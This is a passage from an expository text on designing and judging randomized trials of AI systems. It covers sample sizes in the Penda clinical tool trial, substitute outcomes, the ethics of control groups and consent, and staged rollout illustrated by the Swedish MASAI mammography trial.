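The effect assumed in the trial plan was very optimistic. In the earlier rollout, which had not finished when the team planned the trial, physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. Even if clinicians' errors caused every treatment failure, preventing 16% of those errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%, unless the tool prevented the most dangerous ones. A trial would need about 27,700 patients per group to detect that difference. A regulator reviewing a trial plan should therefore ask why the assumed effect is plausible and check the arithmetic.

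### Why adding patients stops helping

The formula assumes that each patient provides independent information, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if a clinician's patients are no more alike in outcome than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome.

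The usual remedy, according to Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, is to calculate the size for a trial that randomizes individuals and multiply it by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician. The Penda team expected about 90 and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056. This raises the required number of patients per group from 2,300 to about 3,500. After allowing for a 10% loss to follow-up, the trial needed about 7,700 patients in total, and the team aimed for 9,000. The assumed design effect seems to have been reasonable, since the published confidence interval is about as wide as a design effect of 1.4 would make it.

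A small increase in ρ can greatly increase the number of patients a trial needs. *Community delivery of antiretroviral drugs* reports an HIV trial in Tanzania that used a value of 0.03. With 90 patients per clinician, that value would give a design effect of 3.7, and the Penda trial would have needed well over twice as many patients. Unequal numbers of patients per clinician generally raise the required number further.

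The table shows how much the researchers would have gained by running the trial longer, with 50 clinicians in each group and ρ at 0.0056. The last column gives the number of individually randomized patients who would provide as much information.

| Patients per clinician | Patients per group | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4,500 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
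| 180 | 9,000 | 2.0 | 4,500 |
| 360 | 18,000 | 3.0 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 6.6 | 7,600 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 57 | 8,800 |

The last column can never exceed 50/ρ, or about 8,900, however many patients each clinician sees. Extra patients give a more precise estimate of how those 50 clinicians perform, but not of how others would. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a trial with a fixed number of clusters may therefore be unable to reach its target, no matter how many patients it enrols.

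Detecting a 23% reduction takes the equivalent of 12,900 independent patients per group, so on these assumptions Penda's trial, with roughly 100 clinicians, could not have reached 80% power even if it had run for years. The actual trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting such a reduction. At 90 patients per clinician, it would have needed about 430 clinicians and 38,600 patients to reach 80% power. A regulator could make a trial of that size possible by having several clinic chains run it together.

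Recruiting sicker patients would also make the trial smaller. If treatment failed in 8% of them under current practice, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 3,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering, instead of 12,900. The result would apply only to similar patients, but these are the patients a good alert could help most.

### What the 100,000 and 139,000 figures mean

Agweyu and colleagues write that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare clinical events. Two outside academics calculated this while the team was considering adding serious adverse events as another primary outcome. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer at PATH, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000 when discussing treatment failures.

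The larger figure fits hospitalization and death better. About 0.37% of control patients were hospitalized or died. Detecting a 23% reduction in that rate takes about 71,600 patients per group, or 143,000 in all, before adjusting for clustering. With 139,000 patients and the planned design effect, researchers could detect a reduction in treatment failures as small as about one-eighth. A required number of patients therefore means little without the outcome and effect size it assumes.

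Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so it might find enough patients within months. It could not find enough clinicians.

### Harms too rare to appear

Agweyu and colleagues call the AI assistance safe in their abstract, but warn in their discussion that the trial could not reliably detect rare severe harms. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool.

By the rule of three, if researchers see no case of a harm among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the harm affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

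For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the limit is 3/4,693, or about one in 1,560. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 250 people in Penda's 400,000 yearly visits. The true number may well be zero, but the trial can't rule out 250. The rule also assumes that patients are independent and that reviewers recognize every harm the tool causes, which is hard to do when a clinician trusts a green light and stops looking.

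To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need to observe no such harm among 30,000 patients in the AI group. Comparing all serious events in the two groups avoids relying on reviewers' judgments about cause, but that comparison is imprecise too. The adjusted odds ratio for hospitalization or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds.

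Evidence from the tool's first version gives reason to take rare harm seriously. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had used that version. Physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of the final records reflected some of that advice. Follow-up found no resulting injuries, but by the rule of three, 67 cases without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to 4.5% when a clinician adopts such advice. The first version worked differently from the one in the trial, so these figures don't carry over directly.

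### When better notes stand in for better health

A trial can be smaller if it measures something more common than patient outcomes. It could use a substitute outcome, which stands in for the result people care about. For example, it could count errors in clinicians' notes instead of patients who stay ill.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the earlier Penda rollout. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and clinicians within each clinic were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

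The study did not show better health outcomes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. More than 60% of patients didn't answer these calls, so the comparison is also weak. The study still attracted wide attention. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, it felt like a turning point to people in the field, who had waited years for evidence on health outcomes.

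Clinicians' notes are a poor substitute for patient outcomes here. The study's figures imply that the physicians who reviewed the notes saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of patients still felt unwell a week later. Most patients in primary care recover from a cold or an upset stomach whatever the clinician writes down, so most errors can't affect how they feel by then. Pairs of physicians who read the same notes also agreed on what counted as an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

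A tool that checks notes can improve the notes more than the care. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI wrote longer notes. They also found a larger improvement in treatment when language models did the rating than when physicians did. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write what a language model rates highly.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient. The physician later rated both versions of the plan, in random order and without being told which one the model had influenced.

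The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans. Revision reduced that share by less than one percentage point, with a rough interval from a 4-point reduction to a 2-point increase. The model led health workers to order fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

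For 59 of these patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the records alone. By their ratings, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the physicians on site saw a reduction of only 4 points, with a rough interval from 13 points fewer to 6 more. The 59 were not typical, because the researchers had picked cases with serious errors or large changes in quality. The academics may also have been right, since much of the disagreement seems to be about uncontrolled high blood pressure, where they placed more value on the extra care the model recommended. Still, a tool can look much better when reviewers rate it from records alone than when physicians who met the patients rate it.

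Abaluck and colleagues needed only a few hundred patients because they compared two plans for the same person. A regulator could require a study like this before a full trial, but it can't replace the trial. No patient received the care as revised on the model's advice, so nobody knows whether it would have made them healthier.

A substitute outcome is acceptable when earlier trials have shown that improving it also improves health. Blood pressure qualifies because many drug trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. No trials have shown this kind of link for expert ratings of notes, and at Penda these ratings improved in both studies without a detectable benefit to patients.

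Patients' reports can mislead as well. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medication (7.9%) than if all their medication was appropriate (12.3%). Some patients are apparently satisfied with an antibiotic they don't need. If an AI tool stops clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, more patients may return with the same symptoms, and a trial that counts return visits as failures would rate the tool lower because of its good advice.

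### How long a trial should last

Researchers have to decide how long staff will use the tool and how long to follow each patient. Staff need time to get used to the tool. In the first month of the earlier rollout, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, and the confidence interval included no effect. The reduction reached 13% after Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. A one-month trial would have missed most of that improvement. The later trial lasted 12 weeks but added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested a weaker program than the one that produced the improvement. If Penda planned to coach clinicians after a wider rollout, the trial should have included the coaching.

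Following patients for 14 days is reasonable for malaria or pneumonia, but too short for conditions that cause harm over years. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert. If his fever and stuffy nose had cleared up within two weeks, the trial could have counted that visit as a success.

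The same applies to high blood pressure, which clinicians newly diagnosed in 285 of the trial's adult patients. Only 59 of them started treatment, 23 in the AI group and 36 in the control group. Even if the tool had doubled the number on treatment, nearly all the strokes this prevented would have happened more than 14 days later.

Longer follow-up has drawbacks. More patients change their phone numbers or move away, and losing them matters most when the outcome is rare. The trial lost about 1% of its patients, but 61 of the 90 lost patients were in the AI group, and if many of those 61 had become seriously ill, the result could have changed. Patients may also return to the clinic and see a clinician from the other group, which gradually erases the difference between the groups. And by the time long-term results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model.

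Researchers can limit these costs by following only some patients for longer. The Penda team called everyone on day 14. It could also have measured blood pressure after six months in every adult who had a high reading at the first visit, whether or not the clinician diagnosed hypertension. Measuring only the diagnosed patients would leave out those the clinicians had missed.

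## The ethics of control groups and consent

A trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect a modest benefit from Penda's AI tool. Half of them would see clinicians who use the tool, and the rest would see clinicians who don't. Critics can object that the control group misses out on a tool that catches dangerous mistakes, or that the AI group is being experimented on with a tool that nobody has proved safe.

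People who object that a trial deprives the control group of a benefit or exposes the AI group to harm assume they already know whether the tool helps or harms, which is what the trial is meant to find out. When the American trials of arrest for domestic violence began in the 1980s, nobody could have known whether victims would fare better if their partners were arrested or warned. A critic could have objected that a warning left victims less protected, but 23 years after the Milwaukee trial, more of the victims whose partners were assigned to arrest had died, though that finding may be a fluke.

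The two complaints are not quite equal, though. If a system is new, people in the control group get what they would have got without a trial, while the others face a new risk. That risk is a good reason to run a silent trial first. The control group's complaint is stronger when researchers take away a tool that staff already use or withhold one that experts agree works.

### How uncertain experts must be

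Doctors should give each patient the best treatment they know of, so a doctor who thinks one arm of a trial is better seems to do wrong by letting chance decide the treatment. The usual answer is that a trial is ethical only in equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which arm is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions of this idea.

Theoretical equipoise means that the evidence for the two treatments is exactly balanced. Freedman pointed out that this rarely happens. Researchers test a treatment because something suggests that it works, and the first pair of patients with different results shifts the evidence further. Under this standard, Jason Hanson, the Dane County commissioner who called the bail score his best tool, could not have taken part in the trial.

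Clinical equipoise exists when the expert community disagrees, or soon would, about which treatment is better. A researcher can still run a trial if she strongly prefers one treatment, as long as she recognizes that competent colleagues disagree, though she may have to tell participants her preference. Freedman also required a design that can be expected to settle the dispute if the trial succeeds. An agency that runs a trial that is far too small exposes people to risk and learns almost nothing. The Philadelphia police trial would have failed Freedman's requirement because it was unlikely to detect even a large drop in crime.

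Freedman's standard also rules out trials of treatments that no expert supports, even if their promoters want one. A vendor's confidence in its own product should therefore not be enough to justify a trial.

Clinical equipoise works less well when experts disagree about values. Suppose everyone accepts that a bail score reduces cash bail by six percentage points and increases re-arrests by one. A public defender may welcome the trade and a prosecutor may reject it, and a larger trial would not settle their argument. Patients can often settle such questions for themselves by staying out of a trial if they prefer one treatment's side effects, but a defendant can't choose how a court weighs liberty against crime. Elected officials should set those weights before the trial, and researchers should ask only whether experts disagree about the effects.

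Interim results create a different problem when they favor the AI but don't settle whether it works. Suppose a trial of a sepsis alert is to include 4,000 patients per group. Halfway through, 160 of 2,000 patients with the alert have died (8%), compared with 200 of 2,000 without it (10%). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Clinical equipoise may remain, because early differences often shrink and many hospitals would want more evidence. But if the estimate is right, treating another 2,000 control patients without the alert will result in about 40 more deaths.

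Freedman accepts this as long as the results are too weak to change the minds of open-minded clinicians. That position is reasonable because a hospital that stops a trial too soon may install a useless alert for every future patient. But deciding when to stop is still a judgment about other people's lives, and the researchers want their trial to succeed, so an independent committee should make the decision using stopping rules fixed in advance.

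### Who can consent

Patients can usually refuse to join a drug trial and still get ordinary care, but people affected by official decisions often have no such choice. Residents can't opt out of a patrol car on their street, for example. A defendant in Dane County had a few minutes in front of the official who would decide his bail, so he might have agreed to anything. In Allegheny County, call screeners see a family's score while deciding whether to send an investigator. Asking the parents for consent at that point would alert them to the report, and those with the most to hide could refuse.

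Refusals can also distort a trial. If the most frightened defendants decline, the results cover only those who agreed to take part. Researchers therefore use several substitutes for individual consent, none of which protects people as well as consent does.

| Approach | Who decides | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The person affected | A patient choosing whether to use a chatbot | Pressure, and refusals that skew the sample |
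| Consent by staff | The judge, nurse or caseworker | Trials that change how staff work | Staff can't consent for the people they deal with |
| Waiver | An ethics review board | Low-risk trials that consent would make impracticable | The people affected have no say |
| Community consultation | Residents or their representatives | Patrols and other measures that cover a whole area | The people most affected may not attend |

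The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research involving people, normally requires individual consent. A review board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Vogt, Heck and colleagues report in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that boards customarily grant waivers on these grounds for low-risk trials of everyday practice.

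Minimal risk is difficult to define for a bail trial because a night in jail is a serious harm, but an arrestee could face one with or without the trial. A board should therefore look at the risk the trial adds. Among Dane County arrestees who scored 5 for new crime, the printout shifted 13 of every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. A board that knew this in advance should hesitate to call the risk minimal, even though other arrestees got milder decisions.

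Since 2012, the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* has guided researchers who randomize whole groups, such as clinics. Its 15 recommendations include guidance on how to identify research participants. In a trial of a decision aid, the participants include the staff, because researchers change how they work. It is less clear whether staff may refuse to take part, and *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* notes the same uncertainty about health workers whom researchers train. An employer can reasonably require nurses to use new software, but it should not use trial data to discipline them, because they might then follow bad advice to protect themselves.

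Consent from staff alone may not be enough when a trial tests an AI system that affects their patients. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* argues that patients affected only indirectly are not research subjects, provided that researchers neither deal with them nor collect their private health information. Its example is a study that encourages doctors to follow evidence-based guidelines, which poses no added risk to patients. An untested AI system lacks such evidence, so the argument doesn't extend to a patient whose nurse acts on a new alert.

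A police chief or chief judge can allow a trial in their institution, but under the Ottawa Statement this permission doesn't replace the consent of individuals. Where a trial affects a whole community, researchers should also consult its members early enough to change the design. Residents of Philadelphia, for example, might have accepted marked police cars but objected to plain-clothes officers in unmarked ones.

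Current practice falls short of these standards. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) examined consent in stepped-wedge trials. Of the trials that included a statement about patients' consent, almost half had waived or not obtained it, and many gave no clear reason.

European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires informed consent when developers test high-risk systems on real people before release (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests can proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must have no negative effect on anyone, and the developer must delete the personal data afterwards.

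That exception covers little more than silent trials, because if police act on a new forecast, nobody can promise that the test won't lead to a needless stop or search. A bail court is probably not a law enforcement authority under the Act's definition, and a child-protection agency normally isn't one, so trials in either would need consent from each person tested.

Once a system is on the market, the Act does not require an agency to get consent before using it on everyone. This has some logic, because the system must meet the Act's other requirements before sale, but those don't include a randomized trial. A county could therefore find it easier to use a bail score on every defendant than to test it on half of them.

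### Why people object to trials

Many members of the public draw the same distinction. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. They rated his decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and the average was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

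None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four studies whose written comments the researchers coded, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although the policy was equally untested and the director imposed it on everyone. Health professionals reacted much as the public did. Some participants thought that experts already knew, or should know, what worked. An official who announces a trial admits that he doesn't know, which can make him look less competent than one who imposes an untested policy.

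Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (*Experimentation Aversion*, 2019) offered a simpler explanation for why people seem to dislike experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each bad for 30%, but 60% would object to getting one of the two at random, even though they have nothing against experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and people's less-favored policy an estimated 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

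The original percentages fit this explanation. In a scenario about autonomous vehicle design, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. If different people objected to each policy, the two groups would add up to 30.5%, enough to account for all the objections to the experiment. But Meyer and colleagues also described a doctor choosing between two approved blood pressure drugs, called only A and B. Nobody had a reason to prefer either drug, yet people still rated the experiment lower.

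In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all but the one on autonomous vehicles, participants on average rated the experiment below their own less-favored policy. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, but 37% ranked it best. Vogt and colleagues later surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople about health care and COVID-19 measures. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both options, while 6% to 35% rated it above both.

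Researchers still dispute how widely the finding applies. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, presented seven replications with 5,200 participants and concluded that they showed no common pattern of aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the one exact replication had reproduced the effect, and that the other six had changed too many details at once for anyone to tell which changes mattered.

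People may also behave differently when their choice has consequences. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans how a program that replaces old refrigerators should contact low-income households. Only 39% considered an experiment the morally best option, but 61% said they would choose one. When a vote could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts and practitioners. Participants could earn money by later predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data. A reminder about a refrigerator is also much less threatening than a bail decision. Still, disapproval in a survey is a poor guide to what people will accept.

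Officials may be more cautious about trials than the public is. Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch large-scale programs with uncertain effects than to phase them in for study, according to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*. An agency that wants support for a trial should tell people that the alternative is to use the same untested system on everyone.

### When a lottery is fair

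Sometimes an agency can't give everyone a new system at once. For example, it may be able to train staff at only five of 20 clinics each quarter. Drawing lots for the order is fairer than starting with the clinics whose managers have the best connections, and the clinics still waiting can serve as a control group.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have a claim to something that only one can have, a lottery gives each of them a chance, which is the next best thing to getting it. People with stronger claims should have better chances, but a slightly weaker claim shouldn't reduce someone's chance to zero. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so if a system always chooses the people with the highest scores,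 those it mistakenly scores too low have no chance at all.

Suppose a county has 100 places in a family support program, and an AI system identifies 100 families at high risk and 200 at moderate risk. The county could give each high-risk family a 60% chance of a place and each moderate-risk family a 20% chance. Researchers could then compare families who got a place with those who didn't at each risk level. That would show whether the support helps the families that the system identifies, but not whether the system chooses better than caseworkers.

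The argument from scarcity applies less well to software, which is easy to copy, than to nurses, patrol officers or places in a program. Once a court has a risk score, it can show it to one more judge at almost no extra cost, so an agency that withholds the score from half the judges has to justify this by uncertainty about whether it works. Even a fair lottery can also feel unfair to the people who lose. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* reports that some people in the control groups of trials in Kenya and South Africa resented seeing others get money by chance.

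In criminal justice, the argument is weaker still. Broome distinguishes claims, which officials can weigh against one another, from rights, which they must respect. A defendant with a legal right to release is not competing for a limited number of places outside jail, so no lottery can justify holding him. Researchers can randomize what a judge knows, as in Dane County, but they should not randomize whether someone goes to jail. The Minneapolis police came closer to doing that when they let chance decide whom to arrest. This was defensible only because the law already let officers choose among all three responses being tested.

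Randomizing only the information that decision-makers see still treats similar people differently. In Dane County, an odd or even case number determined whether the court saw an arrestee's risk score, and this changed some arrestees' chances of a signature bond. An agency can justify that difference only for as long as it takes to learn whether the score helps.

### What researchers owe the people in a trial

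A lottery is fair only among the people in it, so the choice of test sites matters too. If a company tested a bail score only in poor counties and then sold it mainly to rich ones, defendants in the poor counties would bear the risk and defendants elsewhere would get most of the benefit. Researchers should choose sites where people can keep using the system if it works, and should include some wealthier sites. The AI Act requires special protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but this clause does not mention people in custody or families who depend on a welfare office. A deployment gate should protect these groups as well.

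People harmed in a trial should be compensated. The AI Act holds developers liable under ordinary liability law for damage they cause during testing, but that may not help those people much. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients in the AI group suffer a serious complication, compared with 20 of 1,000 in the control group. If the whole difference is real and the AI prevented no complications, it caused ten of the 30, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 30 has only a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the AI, so a court that asks whether this was more likely than not would award them nothing. A fund paid for by the developer that compensates all 30 without proof of cause would be better.

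Researchers also have duties after the trial. Freedman writes that once evidence ends the experts' disagreement, researchers may have to offer the better treatment to everyone already enrolled. With software this is usually easy for future decisions, because the hospital can turn on the alert for every nurse. Past decisions take more work to correct. If a bail score turns out to reduce needless detention, the court should rehear the cases of control defendants who are still in jail, and if the score turns out to increase it, the cases of jailed defendants whose judges saw the score.

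None of this is possible if researchers can't find the participants. The AI Act's law enforcement exception requires data deletion, which protects privacy but would also prevent the agency from contacting anyone about a harm discovered later. Researchers discovered the Milwaukee deaths only because they could still identify the victims after 23 years. An independent body could keep the contact details separate from the trial data and inaccessible to the police.

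### When a trial is the wrong test

Some uses of AI may be wrong however well they work. Suppose that jailing people because an AI system predicted they would commit a crime reduced violence by 20%. Most people would still think it unjust to punish someone for a crime they haven't committed. A trial can't resolve that objection, and running one would violate the rights of everyone randomly assigned to the system.

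The best response is to accept the objection and keep such systems out of trials. Legislators and courts should first decide whether a use is permissible. The AI Act follows this order, since its rules on real-world testing do not lift its bans on certain practices. Passing a trial should never excuse a rights violation. Officials should also be wary of running a trial before the legal question is settled, because a good result would pressure judges to approve the system.

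But many disputes about rights depend partly on facts. Courts often allow a limited intrusion, such as a search or a surveillance camera, if it serves an important purpose and no milder measure would do. If a trial shows that crime forecasts lead to more police stops without reducing crime, that justification fails. A trial can also show that a score leads judges to treat similar defendants of different races differently, which an audit of the score alone could miss.

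Current practice can also be open to ethical objection. Many American defendants stay in jail because they can't afford bail, and a trial that compares cash bail set with and without a score keeps cash bail in both groups. Even if the score clearly improved outcomes, the trial would not show that it is right to jail people for being poor. Legislators who think it is wrong can end the practice without waiting for a trial.

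## Rolling out in stages and deciding when to stop: trials of medical AI

After officials agree that a use of AI is permissible and worth testing, they still have to decide how many people to expose to it at each stage. A hospital can start by exposing no patients, then try the AI on a ward or two, and widen its use only as evidence comes in, much as drug developers do. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) describe such a path for models that predict patients' risks in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. They would let a low-risk model that has done well in outside tests skip the randomized trial, but would require one for a novel or high-risk model.

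### Four stages and the way back

For a sepsis alert, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Who is affected | What lets the alert move up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody, because staff can't see it | It finds most sepsis patients in time to treat them, with a tolerable number of alerts | Poor accuracy overall or in one group of patients |
| Supervised pilot | Patients on one or two wards, where a senior clinician checks every alert | Staff notice the alerts and act on them, and have a routine for software failures | Ignored alerts, delays for other patients, or serious harm linked to an alert |
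| Randomized phase | About half the patients in several hospitals | The result meets a pass mark fixed in advance | Signs of harm, or a result that misses the pass mark |
| Wider rollout | Everyone except a randomly chosen group | The benefit lasts | The group without the alert does as well or better |

The pilot is meant to find practical faults and is too small to show whether patients benefit. Fosset and colleagues describe a program for spotting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on past images but failed in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet caused it to reject images or time out. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* adds that developers should test a system on deliberately difficult input, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before it leaves the silent stage.

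How far back a system has to go depends on the fault. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model becomes less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off the alerts for that group, recalibrates the model, runs the new version silently for seven days and turns the alerts back on. Seven days is enough to catch a broken data feed but probably too short to show that accuracy has recovered. A hospital that treats 2,000 sepsis patients a year would see about 38 in a week, and only some of them would be 70 or older.

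In the last stage, a randomly chosen group, say 10% of clinics, keeps the old practice. Without this group, the hospital would have to compare this year's results with last year's. A 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split for the same precision, but this matters little once a system is in wide use. The group's records are also useful for retraining. If nurses save many of the patients whom the alert flags, a model retrained on those patients' records may learn that such patients were never in danger. Records of patients whose nurses never saw the alert don't have that distortion.

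Once a trial has shown that the new practice saves lives, equipoise is gone and it becomes hard to defend keeping anyone on the old one. The hospital could instead keep a comparison group on the version that passed the trial while other patients get the updates. Little is known about what hospitals do at this stage. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for ways to monitor and retire models, but limited evidence of how organizations do this in routine practice.

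### The Swedish mammography trial

European breast screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader.

From April 2021 to December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara scored the images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images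 without them. Transpara failed to give a score for 0.7% of the women, and their images went through the usual reading.

An ethics authority waived written consent. Invitation letters described the trial, and women could opt out at their appointment, but only 172 did. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read, so that the best readers would not all read for the same group.

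*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a safety check planned after the first 80,000 women. The researchers could halt the trial if radiologists working with AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The trial continued because these radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group. They also needed 44% fewer readings.

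That check came late, after 40,000 women had gone through AI-supported screening. If the detection rate had been 3 per 1,000 instead of 5, radiologists would already have missed 80 cancers that the usual practice would have found. About 31,000 women in total would have been enough to tell those two rates apart with 80% power, by the sample-size formula applied to the Penda trial. The check was also lenient, since a fall to 4 per 1,000 would not have reached the limit. The researchers did have an early warning that took little extra work, because they watched throughout for a drop in the share of women called back for more tests. But they tracked that share across all women in the trial, which would have diluted a problem in the AI group.

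*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the primary outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

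| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no extra false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always better, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Hernström and colleagues argue that the extra cancers mattered, because both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, and screening with AI found 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 without it. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive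 grade, with 100 found with AI and 67 without it.

The share of cancers found at screening, called sensitivity, has the same weakness. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Interval cancers are a better test because women or their doctors find them without the screening program.

### Showing that a system is no worse

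A system that saves labor may be worth having as long as patients do no worse. Because no trial can show that two practices are exactly equal, researchers running a non-inferiority trial fix a margin in advance and try to rule out that the new practice is worse by more than that. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers.

A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. Researchers begin by assuming that the new practice is unacceptably worse, and a trial that is too small usually fails to rule that out. In an ordinary trial, researchers begin by assuming no difference, and they keep that assumption if a small trial finds nothing. This is why the Dane County researchers said that the bail score did no harm, although their data allowed for some.

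The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the control rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

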